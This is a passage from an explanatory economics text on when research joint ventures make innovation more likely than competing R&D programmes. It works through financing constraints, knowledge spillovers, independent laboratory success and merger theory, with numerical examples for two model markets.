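Collusion can make the innovation more likely. If the venture's members in Market A also acted as a monopolist when selling, their combined profit would be 9 with the old technology and 20.25 with the new one. The gain of 11.25 is more than the 10 they would gain if they competed when selling, so the innovation probability would rise from 0.500 to 0.529. But consumers' expected surplus would fall from 13 to about 7.5, which is less than the 8 they would get if the firms competed with the old technology and did no research.

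## How can pooling scarce research money change the answer?

If borrowing is expensive, the money a joint venture saves by ending duplication can let it search more widely. In Brunner and colleagues' full model, each firm has a fixed research budget, B, and pays interest at rate r on anything it borrows beyond B.

The model works the same way if the scarce resource is scientists' time instead of cash. B is then the time of a firm's own scientists, and r is the extra cost of hiring outside ones.

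### Why outside money costs more

Banks find it harder to lend for research than for a factory, because they can estimate what a factory will earn and sell the building if the borrower doesn't pay. Czarnitzki and Giebel (2024), in *Financial constraints for R&D and innovation*, explain that outsiders struggle to judge complex, specialised and uncertain projects, and that most of the money goes on wages, which leave a lender nothing to seize. Brunner and colleagues cite Hall and Lerner (2010) and Kerr and Nanda (2015) for much the same argument.

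It has proved difficult to measure whether a shortage of finance limits firms' research. Many studies looked at whether a firm's research spending moves with its cash flow, but Kaplan and Zingales objected that such a link doesn't prove a shortage. A firm may have more cash and do more research because its prospects have improved. These studies can also miss a real shortage, since firms with cash reserves can keep their research steady when money is short. *Do Financing Constraints Matter for R&D?* (2012) allows for these reserves and for money raised by selling shares, and finds strong evidence that the availability of finance affects research spending.

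Money seems to be scarcer for research than for development, the later work of turning results into products. In *Industrial Research versus Development Investment*, Czarnitzki, Hottenrott and Thorwarth (2009) found that research spending depends more on a firm's own funds than development spending does, and that firms cut research first.

Hall and Lerner described an ideal experiment in which researchers give firms extra cash and see whether they invest it or pass it on to shareholders. Czarnitzki and Giebel used a hypothetical version from a 2014 survey of 3,630 German firms. The firms said what they would do with a windfall worth 10% of their annual sales, and whether they would use a loan of the same size for investment or innovation. Czarnitzki and Giebel classed firms that would spend the windfall on innovation as constrained, and those that would also use the loan for innovation as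 severely constrained.

One study concludes that financial constraints exist but that earlier research may have overestimated them. About two thirds of the constrained firms had no unrealised projects with high expected returns to the firm. Young firms were the most constrained.

A joint venture could still help a firm that would spend a windfall on innovation but refuse a loan. Such a firm has projects that are worthwhile only with its own money, and the venture's savings could fund them. But the answers are only stated intentions, and a firm can easily say that it would innovate more.

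### How borrowing costs shrink the rivals' search

If both rivals spend more than their budgets, any extra project costs a firm (1 + r) × C(t), because the firm must borrow more to fund it. This is true even of a project cheap enough to pay for from the budget, since the firm would then have to borrow more for its other projects.

The two cut-offs from the simpler model become

- (1 + r) × C(t) = PI0 − P00 for the last project that at least one firm funds, and
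- (1 + r) × C(t) = PII − P0I for the last project that both firms fund.

Interest therefore has the same effect as dividing the escape value and the catch-up value by 1 + r. In Market A, an interest rate of 50% reduces them from 12 and 8 to 8 and 5.33. (The figures for Markets A and B are again original calculations.)

| Market A, research competition | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
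| Both firms fund projects up to | 0.444 | 0.421 | 0.348 |
| Innovation probability | 0.545 | 0.522 | 0.444 |
| Total research spending, before interest | 3.86 | 3.41 | 2.23 |

Brunner and colleagues assume that B is smaller than the cost of the projects that both firms fund, so even a firm that funds none of the middle projects has to borrow. When r is 0.5 in Market A, B must be below 0.796.

As long as this holds, a slightly larger budget doesn't change the rivals' research. Each firm borrows a little less, but it still needs a loan for its last project, so it stops at the same point.

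### What the venture does with the pooled budget

A venture has 2B to spend before it needs to borrow. It is willing to use its own money up to the point where C(t) equals the joint gain, but to borrow only up to the earlier point where (1 + r) × C(t) equals the joint gain. What it does depends on where the pooled budget runs out:

- **Before both points.** The venture borrows and continues until (1 + r) × C(t) equals the joint gain. More budget would reduce its borrowing but not widen its search.
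- **Between the two points.** The venture spends exactly 2B. The next project would be worth funding from its own money but not with a loan, so any addition to the budget goes into new research. A small change in the interest rate has no effect.
- **After both points.** The venture stops when C(t) equals the joint gain and leaves the rest of the money unspent. Neither a larger budget nor a lower interest rate would change its research.

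All three can happen in Market A when r is 0.1. The venture would borrow up to 0.476 and use its own money up to 0.500.

| Budget per firm | Pooled budget | What the venture does | Innovation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.50 | Borrows 0.20 | 0.476 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | Spends exactly 1.80 | 0.486 |
| 1.10 | 2.20 | Leaves 0.27 unspent | 0.500 |

The rivals' innovation probability is 0.522 with any of these budgets. The venture's probability stays lower however much money the members pool, because the venture has no reason to fund a project that costs more than 10.

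### The two thresholds

When competition is soft, the joint gain is still larger than the escape value after both are divided by 1 + r, so the venture is more likely to innovate whatever the budget and the interest rate. In Market B, with an interest rate r of 0.5 and a budget B of 0.5, the probability of innovation is 0.318 with rivals and 0.400 with the venture.

When competition is moderate or intense, Brunner and colleagues prove that the venture has the higher innovation probability if and only if both of these conditions hold:

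- **Interest:** r > [(PI0 − PII) − (PII − P00)] / [2 × (PII − P00)]
- **Budget:** B > half the total cost of funding, once each, all the projects that the rivals cover at interest rate r

The interest threshold equals the escape value divided by the joint gain, minus 1. In Market A it is 12/10 − 1 = 0.2, or 20%. A venture using its own money will pay up to 10 for a project. A lone rival using borrowed money will pay up to 12 including interest, so when the interest rate is above 20%, it will pay less than 10 for the project itself.

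If PII equals P00, as when firms with identical goods compete on price, the joint gain is zero and no interest rate is high enough. A third identical firm in Market A lowers the joint gain, which raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4.

The budget threshold ensures that the venture can pay for all the rivals' projects, and at least a little more, without borrowing. It is half the projects' total cost because two firms contribute. Equivalently, the rivals must be spending more on second copies of projects than they borrow, so that ending duplication removes the need for a loan and leaves some money over.

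Market A meets both conditions when r is 0.5 and B is 0.75. Funding each of the rivals' projects once would cost 1.43, so the budget threshold is 0.717. The rivals borrow 0.73 and spend 0.80 on second copies. A venture can therefore fund all the same projects and have 0.07 left, which it spends on projects costing between 8 and about 8.3. Each is worth 10 to the members but would cost at least 12 to fund with a loan at 50% interest.

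| Market A, B = 0.75 | r = 0.5, rivals | r = 0.5, venture | r = 0.1, rivals | r = 0.1, venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation probability | 0.444 | 0.453 | 0.522 | 0.476 |
| Total research spending, before interest | 2.23 | 1.50 | 3.41 | 1.70 |
| Spending on second copies | 0.80 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Amount borrowed | 0.73 | 0 | 1.91 | 0.20 |

The venture's lead at the higher interest rate is less than one percentage point, but its research is worth 4.53 to consumers on average, compared with 3.91 for the rivals' research.

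A high interest rate does not put the venture ahead of the rivals unless its budget is also large enough. If B were 0.6 instead of 0.75, the venture's own money would run out at 0.413 and it would be unwilling to borrow to go further, while the rivals would still reach 0.444.

### Less spending and more innovation

Brunner and colleagues prove that whenever a venture in a market with moderate or intense competition raises the probability of innovation, it spends no more than the rivals do. Both rivals borrow, so together they spend more than their combined funds of 2B. A venture that had to borrow would stop searching no later than the rivals, because its joint gain is no larger than the escape value. A venture that searches further must therefore be using only its own money, so it spends at most 2B.

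In Market A, when r is 0.5, the venture cuts spending by a third and makes the innovation more likely. When r is 0.1, it cuts spending by half and makes the innovation less likely. So we can't tell from a fall in spending alone whether the venture made the innovation more or less likely.

When competition is soft, a venture may also spend more than the rivals would. Suppose the two firms' products are unrelated, so that each firm earns 4 without the innovation and 9 with it, whether or not the other firm has it. If borrowing costs nothing extra, the rivals both fund projects up to 0.333 and spend 1.44 in total, while a venture funds projects up to 0.500 and spends 1.93.

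### How often would the conditions hold?

The budget must be large enough for the venture but small enough that both rivals have to borrow. In Market A with r at 0.5, only budgets between 0.717 and 0.796 meet both requirements. When r is just above the threshold of 0.2, the range is 0.966 to 1.108. It shrinks as borrowing becomes more expensive and disappears when r reaches about 2.6. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge the tension between the two requirements, but use an example with identical goods and quantity competition to show that many markets can still satisfy both.

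The venture can still be ahead at budgets above the upper limit, which ensures that both rivals borrow however they divide the middle projects, even if one firm takes all of them. If they divide these projects so that each spends the same amount, both borrow at r = 0.5 until the budget reaches 1.115. Above that, they spend exactly what they have. The venture is then ahead for budgets from 0.717 to about 1.52, by up to 5.6 percentage points. An unequal division can take the rivals further, so equal division is a favourable case for the venture.

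The interest threshold depends on the size of the innovation. With identical goods and quantity competition, Brunner and colleagues find that it equals I/(2s + I), where I is the cost reduction and s is demand net of cost. The threshold is 2.4% if the cost reduction is a twentieth of s, and 20% in Market A, where the cost reduction is half of s. Because r in the model covers the whole life of the research, a 20% premium for outside money is much less extreme than it would be as an annual rate. A premium of two percentage points a year compounds to about 22% over ten years, so slow research could meet the condition at ordinary interest rates.

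Scarce money matters less to the comparison when products are differentiated. In Brunner and colleagues' example with price competition, ventures make innovation more likely in a large set of markets, but competition is soft in almost all of them. The venture's advantage depends on the cost of borrowing in only a very small set of markets.

Brunner and colleagues also point out that their assumptions are conservative, because a venture might borrow more cheaply than its members could separately. Lenders face less risk if the venture makes innovation more likely or profits less variable. In Market A, for example, a firm competing alone may fall behind and earn only 1, while a member of the venture earns at least 4.

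Cheaper loans could make up for a small budget. If the rivals in Market A pay 50% interest, a venture that pays less than 25% will search further than the rivals do, even if its members have no money of their own. But the interest condition must still hold. If the rivals pay only 10%, they fund projects costing up to 10.9, while a venture with an interest-free loan would fund projects costing only up to 10.

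### Do firms short of money join ventures?

If firms form ventures partly because money is scarce, those with less money should be more eager to join. In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (2022), Sovinsky studied American ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 and found that firms with tighter finances than the other members were more likely to join.

This is weak evidence. Sovinsky was mainly studying collusion, and the financial measure, based on free cash flow, was one of several control variables. The article gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and does not claim that the link is causal. It also notes that one might expect the opposite pattern, because firms with plenty of cash can keep investing without loans, which makes them more attractive partners.

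Collaboration may also make firms less dependent on their own cash. In *Collaborative R&D as a Strategy to Attenuate Financing Constraints*, Czarnitzki and Hottenrott (2012) followed firms in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Firms that collaborated with competitors depended less on internal funds, both for research alone and for research and development together. Collaboration with scientific institutions reduced this dependence only for research, and collaboration with customers or suppliers didn't reduce it for either. In *Inter-organizational collaboration and financing constraints for R&D* (2017), Czarnitzki and Hottenrott again found that collaborating firms rely less on internal funding for research, even after allowing for the kinds of firm that choose to collaborate.

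Pooling money and sharing facilities could explain this, but so could better access to loans. Czarnitzki and Hottenrott argue that being chosen as a partner is a sign of quality, because another firm in the same field can judge a project better than a bank can.

The difference between working with competitors and working with suppliers is some evidence that avoiding duplication matters. Competitors are more likely than a firm and its supplier to be paying for the same research. A supplier's approval should also reassure a bank, so if cooperation helped only by reassuring banks, working with suppliers ought to have helped too. But the Flemish study didn't record which projects the firms would have duplicated, and the fact that firms relied less on internal cash doesn't show that they tried a wider range of approaches.

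## What difference does it make when knowledge leaks to rivals?

The argument that joint ventures help when money is scarce is fairly new. The older and still dominant argument is that they help when knowledge leaks to rivals. Researchers change employers, competitors take products apart, and patents cover only some of what a firm has learned. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, traces the dilemma this creates to Kenneth Arrow, who observed in 1962 that society gains when new knowledge spreads, but that firms then have less reason to produce it. A joint venture might avoid the dilemma because its members agree to share both the results and the costs before work starts.

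### Research that always works

American and European authorities relaxed their rules on joint research in 1984 and 1985. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) then introduced the model on which most later work builds. Two firms sell identical goods. Each chooses how much research to do and then how much to sell. If a firm does an amount x of research, its own unit cost is certain to fall by x, and its rival's falls by βx, where β is the share that leaks. The research costs γx²/2, so doubling the reduction in unit cost quadruples the cost of the research.

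As in Market A, a firm's profit before paying for research is proportional to the square of

s + 2 × (fall in its own unit cost) − (fall in its rival's unit cost),

where s is demand net of cost. One unit of the firm's own research adds 2 − β to this expression, because it lowers the firm's cost by 1 and the rival's by β. One unit of the rival's research adds 2β − 1, because it lowers the firm's cost by β and the rival's by 1.

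A firm deciding alone considers only the 2 − β. Firms that set their research together also count what each one's research does to the other, so they consider (2 − β) + (2β − 1), which is 1 + β. They do more research than rivals when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which means when β is greater than one half. Below one half, a rival's research does more harm than good, and coordinated firms cut back to spare each other. The full solutions are

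- separate firms: x = s(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- coordinated firms: x = s(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

where b is the slope of demand. The table applies them to Market A's demand and costs, with γ set at 20. (This and the other calculations for particular markets are original.)

| Share that leaks, β | Research per firm, separate | Research per firm, coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
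| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Cooperation in this model means only that the firms plan their research together. They share no more knowledge than would have leaked anyway, so the model describes a research cartel rather than a joint venture, as Hinloopen points out.

When little knowledge leaks, such a cartel raises the firms' profits at their customers' expense. If β is zero and the firms choose their research separately, each earns 3.75 after paying for it, less than the 4 each would earn if neither did any. But a firm that stopped its research while its rival continued would earn only 2.25. Amir, Garcia and colleagues show in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels* that firms face this dilemma whenever leaks are weak, and that consumers and society benefit from it. In the example, coordinating raises each firm's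 profit to 4.44 and lowers consumer surplus from 12.5 to 9.9.

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also consider firms that collude when selling. If leaks are strong, these firms do the most research, since they keep more of the gain, but they sell the least. Even their research falls short of the social optimum. For leaks of 0.4 or less, research competition comes closest to the social optimum. The 1988 article got this ranking wrong because of a reversed inequality, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected the error in an erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*.

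### Adding an agreement to share

Kamien, Muller and Zang separated the decision to plan together from the decision to share, which gives four regimes. They also treated leaks differently, counting part of a rival's research spending as if it were the firm's own. Two laboratories that share everything are then exactly as productive as one laboratory with their combined budget. *Cooperation in the Classroom* (Goeree and Hinloopen, 2005) uses a simple version for teaching, in which a firm's unit cost falls by the square root of the money invested.

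The next table gives the four regimes for the same market when nothing leaks outside an agreement.

| Regime | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Total research spending | Consumer surplus plus profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research competition | 0.50 | 5.00 | 20.0 |
| Research cartel | 0.22 | 0.99 | 18.8 |
| Sharing without joint planning | 0.22 | 0.49 | 19.3 |
| Research joint venture | 0.50 | 2.50 | 22.5 |

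Firms that share research without planning it together spend the least, because each would rather wait for the other to pay. Members of a research cartel limit their spending to avoid harming each other. A joint venture has neither problem and achieves the same cost reduction as the rivals for half the money.

The venture also cuts costs by more than rivals do when some knowledge leaks between them without an agreement. If half of research spending leaks, the rivals' costs fall by 0.35, while the venture's still fall by 0.50. Kamien and colleagues found that joint planning with full sharing gives the highest total of consumer surplus and profits when firms compete on quantity, and in most cases when they compete on price.

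The best venture may not include every firm in the industry. Kamien and Zang found that splitting an industry-wide venture into competing ones sometimes lowers prices, and that when it does, two ventures are best. This agrees with the four-firm example above, in which two rival ventures were more likely to innovate than one.

Sharing research without joint planning does badly in the Kamien model partly because of how that model treats leaks. *R&D cooperation and spillovers* (Badra, Chopard and Liu, 2026) compares the regimes in this model and in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's. It reports that the Kamien model consistently predicts lower welfare from research joint ventures, a term that appears to mean sharing without joint planning. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, however, such a venture can produce higher welfare than both research competition and a research cartel, as long as leaks stay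 below a threshold.

The example market follows the same pattern. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's version, firms that plan their research separately but share all the results spend 1.25 on it in total, and each firm's cost falls by 0.50. Consumer surplus plus profits is 23.75, compared with 20 under research competition without leaks. Sharing without joint planning does better than both alternatives until β reaches about 0.51.

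The difference arises because D'Aspremont and Jacquemin add the two firms' cost reductions together, as if their laboratories never discovered the same thing. Since research gets more expensive as a firm does more of it, two laboratories sharing their results are then much more productive than one with the same total budget. If rivals would work on the same ideas, this model overstates the benefit of uncoordinated sharing. Badra, Chopard and Liu's result is therefore a good reason to ask how much the firms' research overlaps before relying on either model's welfare ranking.

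Because research always works in both models, neither shows whether a venture makes a breakthrough more likely.

### Leaks when only one project is right

To apply the same idea to uncertain projects, suppose that when only one firm finds the innovation, its rival obtains it anyway with probability q. The lone innovator then earns PII instead of PI0, so its expected gain falls by q × (PI0 − PII). The escape value becomes

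PI0 − P00 − q × (PI0 − PII).

The members of a joint venture share every discovery, so a leak between them changes nothing and the joint gain is still 2 × (PII − P00). Brunner and colleagues show that, without borrowing costs, the venture has the higher innovation probability exactly when

q > 1 − (PII − P00)/(PI0 − PII).

In Market B the right-hand side is negative, so the venture is ahead whatever the chance of a leak. In Market A the venture is ahead only when q is above 1 − 5/7, or 2/7 (about 0.29). At that threshold the escape value, 12 − 7q, has fallen to the joint gain of 10.

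Leaks also reduce duplication, because a firm whose rival succeeds may get the innovation without developing it. The catch-up value therefore falls to (1 − q) × (PII − P0I), which is 8 × (1 − q) in Market A.

| Market A, chance of a leak | 0 | 2/7 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation probability, rivals | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.459 | 0.333 |
| Innovation probability, venture | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
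| Both rivals fund projects up to | 0.444 | 0.364 | 0.286 | 0 |
| Total research spending, rivals | 3.86 | 2.81 | 2.06 | 0.72 |
| Total research spending, venture | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |

The reason for preferring a venture changes as leaks become more likely. With no leaks, a venture saves the firms 1.43 on duplicate projects but searches less widely than they would as rivals. When a leak is certain, the rivals duplicate nothing, so a venture has no duplicate spending to save. It does better because it searches much more widely, spending more than twice as much as the rivals. Someone who judged ventures only by how much duplication they remove would rate them lowest when leaks are most likely, even though that is when they raise the probability of innovation most.

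In Market A, leaks make consumers worse off, because the loss of research outweighs the wider use of what the firms find. The rivals' research is worth 4.90 to consumers on average when nothing leaks, 4.12 when half of lone discoveries leak and 3.33 when all of them do. The venture's research, by comparison, is worth 5.00.

### Why the threshold is no longer one half

Most of the difference between the threshold of 2/7 and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's threshold of one half comes from the kind of cooperation.

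In Market A, members of a research cartel plan together but share only what leaks. When one member makes a discovery, the other gains 5 if it leaks and loses 3 if it doesn't. Joint planning widens the search if the other member gains on average. If q is the probability of a leak, this requires 5q > 3(1 − q), or q above 3/8. More generally, with identical goods and quantity competition, the cartel's threshold is (2s − I)/(4s), where I is the cost reduction. As the innovation gets smaller, the threshold approaches one half, as in the older model.

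For a joint venture in the same kind of market, the threshold is 2I/(2s + 3I). If the cost reduction I is a twentieth of s, this threshold is less than 5%, while the cartel's is still 49%. For small improvements, even a slight chance of a leak therefore puts a joint venture ahead of competing programmes, provided that its members share what they find.

Katz (1986) reached a compatible conclusion with a different model in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*. He found that industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when competition in the product market is weak, knowledge would leak without cooperation, and members are technically able to share a great deal.

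Goeree and Hinloopen quote the economist Zvi Griliches, who concluded in 1992 that knowledge leaks, or spillovers, occur in many industries and may be quite large. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggest that general, early-stage research leaks more than the development of a particular product. They also expect more leaks where products are standardised, because a firm can more easily build a rival's results into its own version.

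Standardised products complicate the case for a venture, though. They make leaks more likely, but they also tend to make competition fiercer, which raises the chance of a leak that a venture needs. With identical goods and price competition, PII and P00 are both zero and no leak is large enough. It would therefore be a mistake to recommend a venture just because an industry's secrets are hard to keep. (A single probability also hides how long copying takes, which matters when firms are racing.)

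### Leaks and costly borrowing

Leaks reduce what a lone innovator expects to gain, and interest on a loan increases what it has to pay for the research. Both discourage rivals from the most expensive projects they would otherwise have funded. A venture doesn't lose anything from leaks between its members, and it doesn't need a loan if its members have pooled enough money.

In Market A, if knowledge leaks with probability q, the interest rate above which the venture can be ahead falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.7q. A 10% chance of a leak lowers it from 20% to 13%. The venture also needs less money, because the rivals it has to beat cover fewer projects.

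Suppose each firm in Market A has a research budget of 1. A 10% chance of a leak or a 15% interest rate on its own would leave the rivals more likely to innovate than the joint venture, but the two together would make the venture more likely to innovate.

| Market A, budget of 1 per firm | Rivals | Venture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a leak, no interest | 0.531 | 0.500 |
| No leaks, 15% interest | 0.511 | 0.500 |
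| 10% chance of a leak, 15% interest | 0.496 | 0.500 |

Brunner and colleagues prove that if a venture is more likely than competition to produce the innovation at one leak rate and one interest rate, it remains more likely when either rate is higher, provided that both rivals would still have to borrow. The venture's lead in the table is tiny, but the example shows that leaks and financial constraints can together give a venture the advantage even when neither is enough alone. An authority that assessed them separately and dismissed each as too small could therefore reach the wrong answer.

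### When sharing costs the firms too much

Firms in a joint venture share technology that might not have leaked if they had worked separately. Jay Pil Choi argued in 1993 that this can put firms off cooperating. In Choi's model, success is uncertain, and each firm's chance of success depends on its own spending. As Mukherjee summarises the argument, cooperation deals with the effects of leaks on research, but sharing the new technology can intensify competition between the firms afterwards, which lowers their combined profit. If the technology probably wouldn't have leaked, the firms may prefer to do their research separately.

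Choi in effect assumes intense competition, where the two firms together earn more when only one innovates than when both do. Neither example market meets this condition. Choi's objection is strongest for large innovations and for products that buyers regard as nearly identical.

Silipo and Weiss (2001), in *Cooperation and Competition in R&D with Uncertainty and Spillovers*, drop the assumption. They call leaks "offsetting" if they reduce the firms' total profit and "incremental" if they increase it. Incremental leaks are more likely with new products than with cheaper production methods, because more sellers may enlarge the market. They are also more likely when the firms' products complement each other or the firms are in different industries. They find that offsetting leaks tend to make competition more profitable than sharing, but that sharing is often better for the firms when leaks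 are incremental.

Firms may want to share knowledge even when none leaks. Mukherjee gives the example of production costs that rise faster than output. One firm supplying the whole market would then have very high costs, so two producers can earn more together than one could alone.

Silipo and Weiss find that whether cooperation increases research depends mostly on how much knowledge leaks, not on whether the leaks raise or lower total profit. Firms can therefore refuse a venture that would have led to more research, because they expect to lose more in the product market than they would gain from the research.

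In the most extreme case, a joint venture would not help even if the firms agreed to it. With Market A's demand and costs, price competition and identical goods, a lone innovator earns 18 and two innovators earn nothing. If nine out of ten lone discoveries leaked, the escape value would fall to 1.8 and the rivals' innovation probability to 0.15, but a joint venture would still do no research.

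## What if rival projects succeed or fail independently?

In the project-choice model, two laboratories working on the right project both make the discovery. In practice, teams can follow the same idea and get different results because one has better equipment, more skill or more luck. A second laboratory on the same project can therefore raise the chance of discovery, so its work is only partly duplication.

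Suppose that two firms each have one laboratory and choose its probability of success, p. This costs each firm kp²/2, where k measures how difficult the research is, so doubling the chance of success quadruples the cost. The laboratories succeed or fail independently, so if each has a 50% chance, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds and a 25% chance that both do.

### What success is worth to each laboratory

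A firm whose laboratory succeeds with probability p, and whose rival's succeeds with probability q, expects to earn

p × [(1 − q) × PI0 + q × PII] + (1 − p) × [(1 − q) × P00 + q × P0I] − kp²/2.

The first bracket is its profit if it succeeds and the second is its profit if it fails. The firm raises p until the difference between the brackets equals the cost of a little more probability, which is kp:

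(1 − q) × (escape value) + q × (catch-up value) = kp.

When the two firms choose the same probability, it is

p = (escape value) / (k + escape value − catch-up value).

A joint venture that runs both laboratories expects a combined profit of

2P00 + (joint gain) × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)] − kp²/2 − kq²/2.

Its condition for the first laboratory is

(1 − q) × (joint gain) = kp,

and if it runs the two laboratories equally hard, p = (joint gain) / (k + joint gain).

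The venture's condition has no term for a second success, because both members already have the innovation after the first. A rival that succeeds second still gains the catch-up value. The wish to catch up only led to duplicate projects in the project-choice model, but here it makes each laboratory work harder. That raises the probability of innovation, because the other laboratory may fail.

Soft competition is therefore no longer enough to put the venture ahead. If p is the probability that each rival would choose, the venture has the higher innovation probability exactly when

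(1 − p) × (joint gain − escape value) > p × (catch-up value).

The left side is positive only if competition is soft. Even then, the right side is larger if p is high enough. This comparison holds for any cost that rises ever faster with p, as long as the venture runs both laboratories equally.

### Market B at three levels of difficulty

In Market B the escape value is 7, the catch-up value is 6 and the joint gain is 10. Each rival chooses p = 7/(k + 1) and the venture chooses p = 10/(k + 10) for each laboratory. (The calculations for particular markets are again original.)

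| Market B | k = 15 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per laboratory, rivals | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Chance of success per laboratory, venture | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Innovation probability, rivals | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Innovation probability, venture | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Total research spending, rivals | 2.87 | 2.22 | 1.17 |
| Total research spending, venture | 2.40 | 2.22 | 1.60 |

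In this example, cooperation makes innovation more likely when each laboratory will probably fail. A firm then rarely has to catch up with a successful rival, so the comparison is mostly between the joint gain of 10 and the escape value of 7. When each laboratory will probably succeed, rivals keep working for fear of being left behind, while the venture cuts back at one laboratory because the other will probably succeed.

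In Market A the joint gain is smaller than the escape value, so rivals are more likely to innovate than the venture at all three levels of difficulty. When k is 20, for example, their innovation probability is 0.75 and the venture's is 0.56. Consumers still do better with the venture, as in the project-choice model. Its research is worth 5.56 to them on average, compared with 4.75 for the rivals' research.

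The next table shows how unlikely success has to be in different markets. As in the earlier comparison of markets, demand net of cost is twice the cost reduction, and g measures how readily buyers switch between the products.

| Market | The venture is ahead if the rivals' innovation probability is below |
|---|---|
| Unrelated products | 0.75 |
| Price competition, g = 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Price competition, g = 0.42 (Market B) | 0.56 |
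| Price competition, g = 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Quantity competition, identical goods (Market A) | never |

No market has a limit above 0.75 unless a firm benefits from its rival's success. The joint gain exceeds the escape value by at most PII − P00, and the catch-up value is at least that large, so the venture can make innovation more likely only if each rival laboratory is more likely to fail than succeed.

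The importance of catching up also changes the effect of leaks. Xing (2018), in *The impact of spillovers on strategic R&D under uncertainty*, combines independent chances of success with leaks like those in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. He finds that a small leak can make rivals spend more if the innovation is large and success is likely. In Market A, if a tenth of each discovery leaks, the escape value falls from 12 to 11.21, but the catch-up value rises from 8 to 8.17 because the leak leaves a firm that is behind with a larger business to improve. The leak therefore makes firms try harder if each expects the other to succeed more than about 82% of the time.

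### Rising production costs

Competition can be soft even when firms sell identical goods and compete on quantity. In Mukherjee's case, production costs rise faster than output, so two producers can earn more in total than one.

In Mukherjee's model the innovation is a new product, so a firm without it earns nothing. A lone innovator earns a monopoly profit M, and two innovators earn D each. The escape value is therefore M, the catch-up value is D and the joint gain is 2D. The conditions for rivals and for a venture are the same as above, and so is the result. If M is larger than 2D, rivals always invest more than the venture. If 2D is larger, the venture invests more when success is unlikely and the rivals invest more when it is likely.

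Suppose the price is 1 minus total output, and a firm that produces q units pays cq². Costs then rise fast enough for two producers' combined profit, 2D, to exceed a single producer's profit, M, when c is above about 0.21. When c is 1, M is 0.125 and 2D is 0.160, and the venture is more likely to innovate than the rivals if the probability that at least one rival innovates would be below 0.52.

Mukherjee suggests that COVID-19 vaccines may have fitted this description. Several research groups succeeded, and making enough doses quickly would have strained any one producer's capacity. But several successes may also indicate that each group had a good chance of success. If so, his result implies that a joint venture between them might have reduced their research effort, even though it would have let every member make any vaccine that worked.

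### Would a venture keep both laboratories open?

All these comparisons assume that the venture puts equal effort into its two laboratories. Economists have debated that assumption for mergers, and the same argument applies to ventures because neither a merged firm nor a venture gains anything from discovering the same product twice.

In *A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation*, Federico, Langus and Valletti (2017) consider several firms that each have one laboratory and are trying to develop the same new product. When two of them merge, the merged firm puts less effort into each of its laboratories, because a success in one reduces the value of a success in the other. Firms outside the merger try harder in response, but in a concentrated industry the chance that nobody innovates rises.

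Federico and colleagues assume that the merged firm splits its effort evenly because of diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of effort in a laboratory raises its chance of success by less than the one before. Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, show that diminishing returns are not enough to justify an even split. The chance that both laboratories fail is the product of their separate chances of failure. An even split minimises that product only if each extra unit of effort cuts a laboratory's remaining chance of failure by a smaller percentage than the one before, which means the probability of failure must be log-convex in effort.

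The cost kp²/2 satisfies this requirement only while a laboratory's chance of success, p, is below one half. Suppose k is 8. If a venture spends 1 in total, it has a 58% chance of at least one success when it splits the money equally between two laboratories, and a 50% chance when it gives all the money to one. If it spends 4, two laboratories have a 91% chance of at least one success, while a single laboratory is certain to succeed.

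The venture therefore closes a laboratory whenever k is below the joint gain, which is 10 in both example markets. In Market B with k at 8, rivals have an innovation probability of 0.95. A venture that ran both laboratories equally would have a probability of 0.80, but its members earn more by running one laboratory and making success certain. In this market, success is certain either way when k is below 6. The venture is more likely than rivals to innovate when k is between 6 and 10, less likely between 10 and 20, and more likely again above 20. In Market A, closing a laboratory makes the venture very slightly more likely to innovate than rivals when k is between 8 and 10.

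Denicolò and Polo's simplest example has the same kind of cost. As the value of the innovation rises, the merged firm eventually switches from two laboratories to one. Their formulas imply that the merger lowers the probability of innovation from 0.89 to 0.75 just before the switch and raises it from 0.89 to 1 just after.

One might object that no laboratory can guarantee success, however much it spends. Federico and colleagues rule out guaranteed success by assuming that the cost of each additional unit of probability grows without limit as success approaches certainty. Denicolò and Polo reply that a cost function satisfying that assumption can be as close as one likes to their own, so the disagreement is about how quickly returns diminish. They cite estimates that a 1% increase in research spending produces between 0.5% and 0.67% more innovation. At both ends of that range, mergers in their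 model discourage small innovations and encourage large ones.

Denicolò and Polo are right about the mathematics, but their objection matters most when research is likely to succeed anyway. In the example above, closing a laboratory raises the innovation probability only when the rivals would have had at least an 89% chance without the closure. For a project that will probably fail, such as a speculative battery chemistry, an even split is the better assumption with this kind of cost, and Federico and colleagues' reasoning holds.

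Federico and Langus worked at the European Commission when they wrote their article. Denicolò and Polo report that the theory played a major role in the Commission's decision on the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. The Commission cleared that merger in 2017, with conditions meant to protect innovation.

Denicolò and Polo also find that a merger is more likely to increase innovation if the firms' projects tend to succeed or fail together. This fits the project-choice model, in which closing a duplicate laboratory never lowers the chance of a discovery.

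#### When a second success has value

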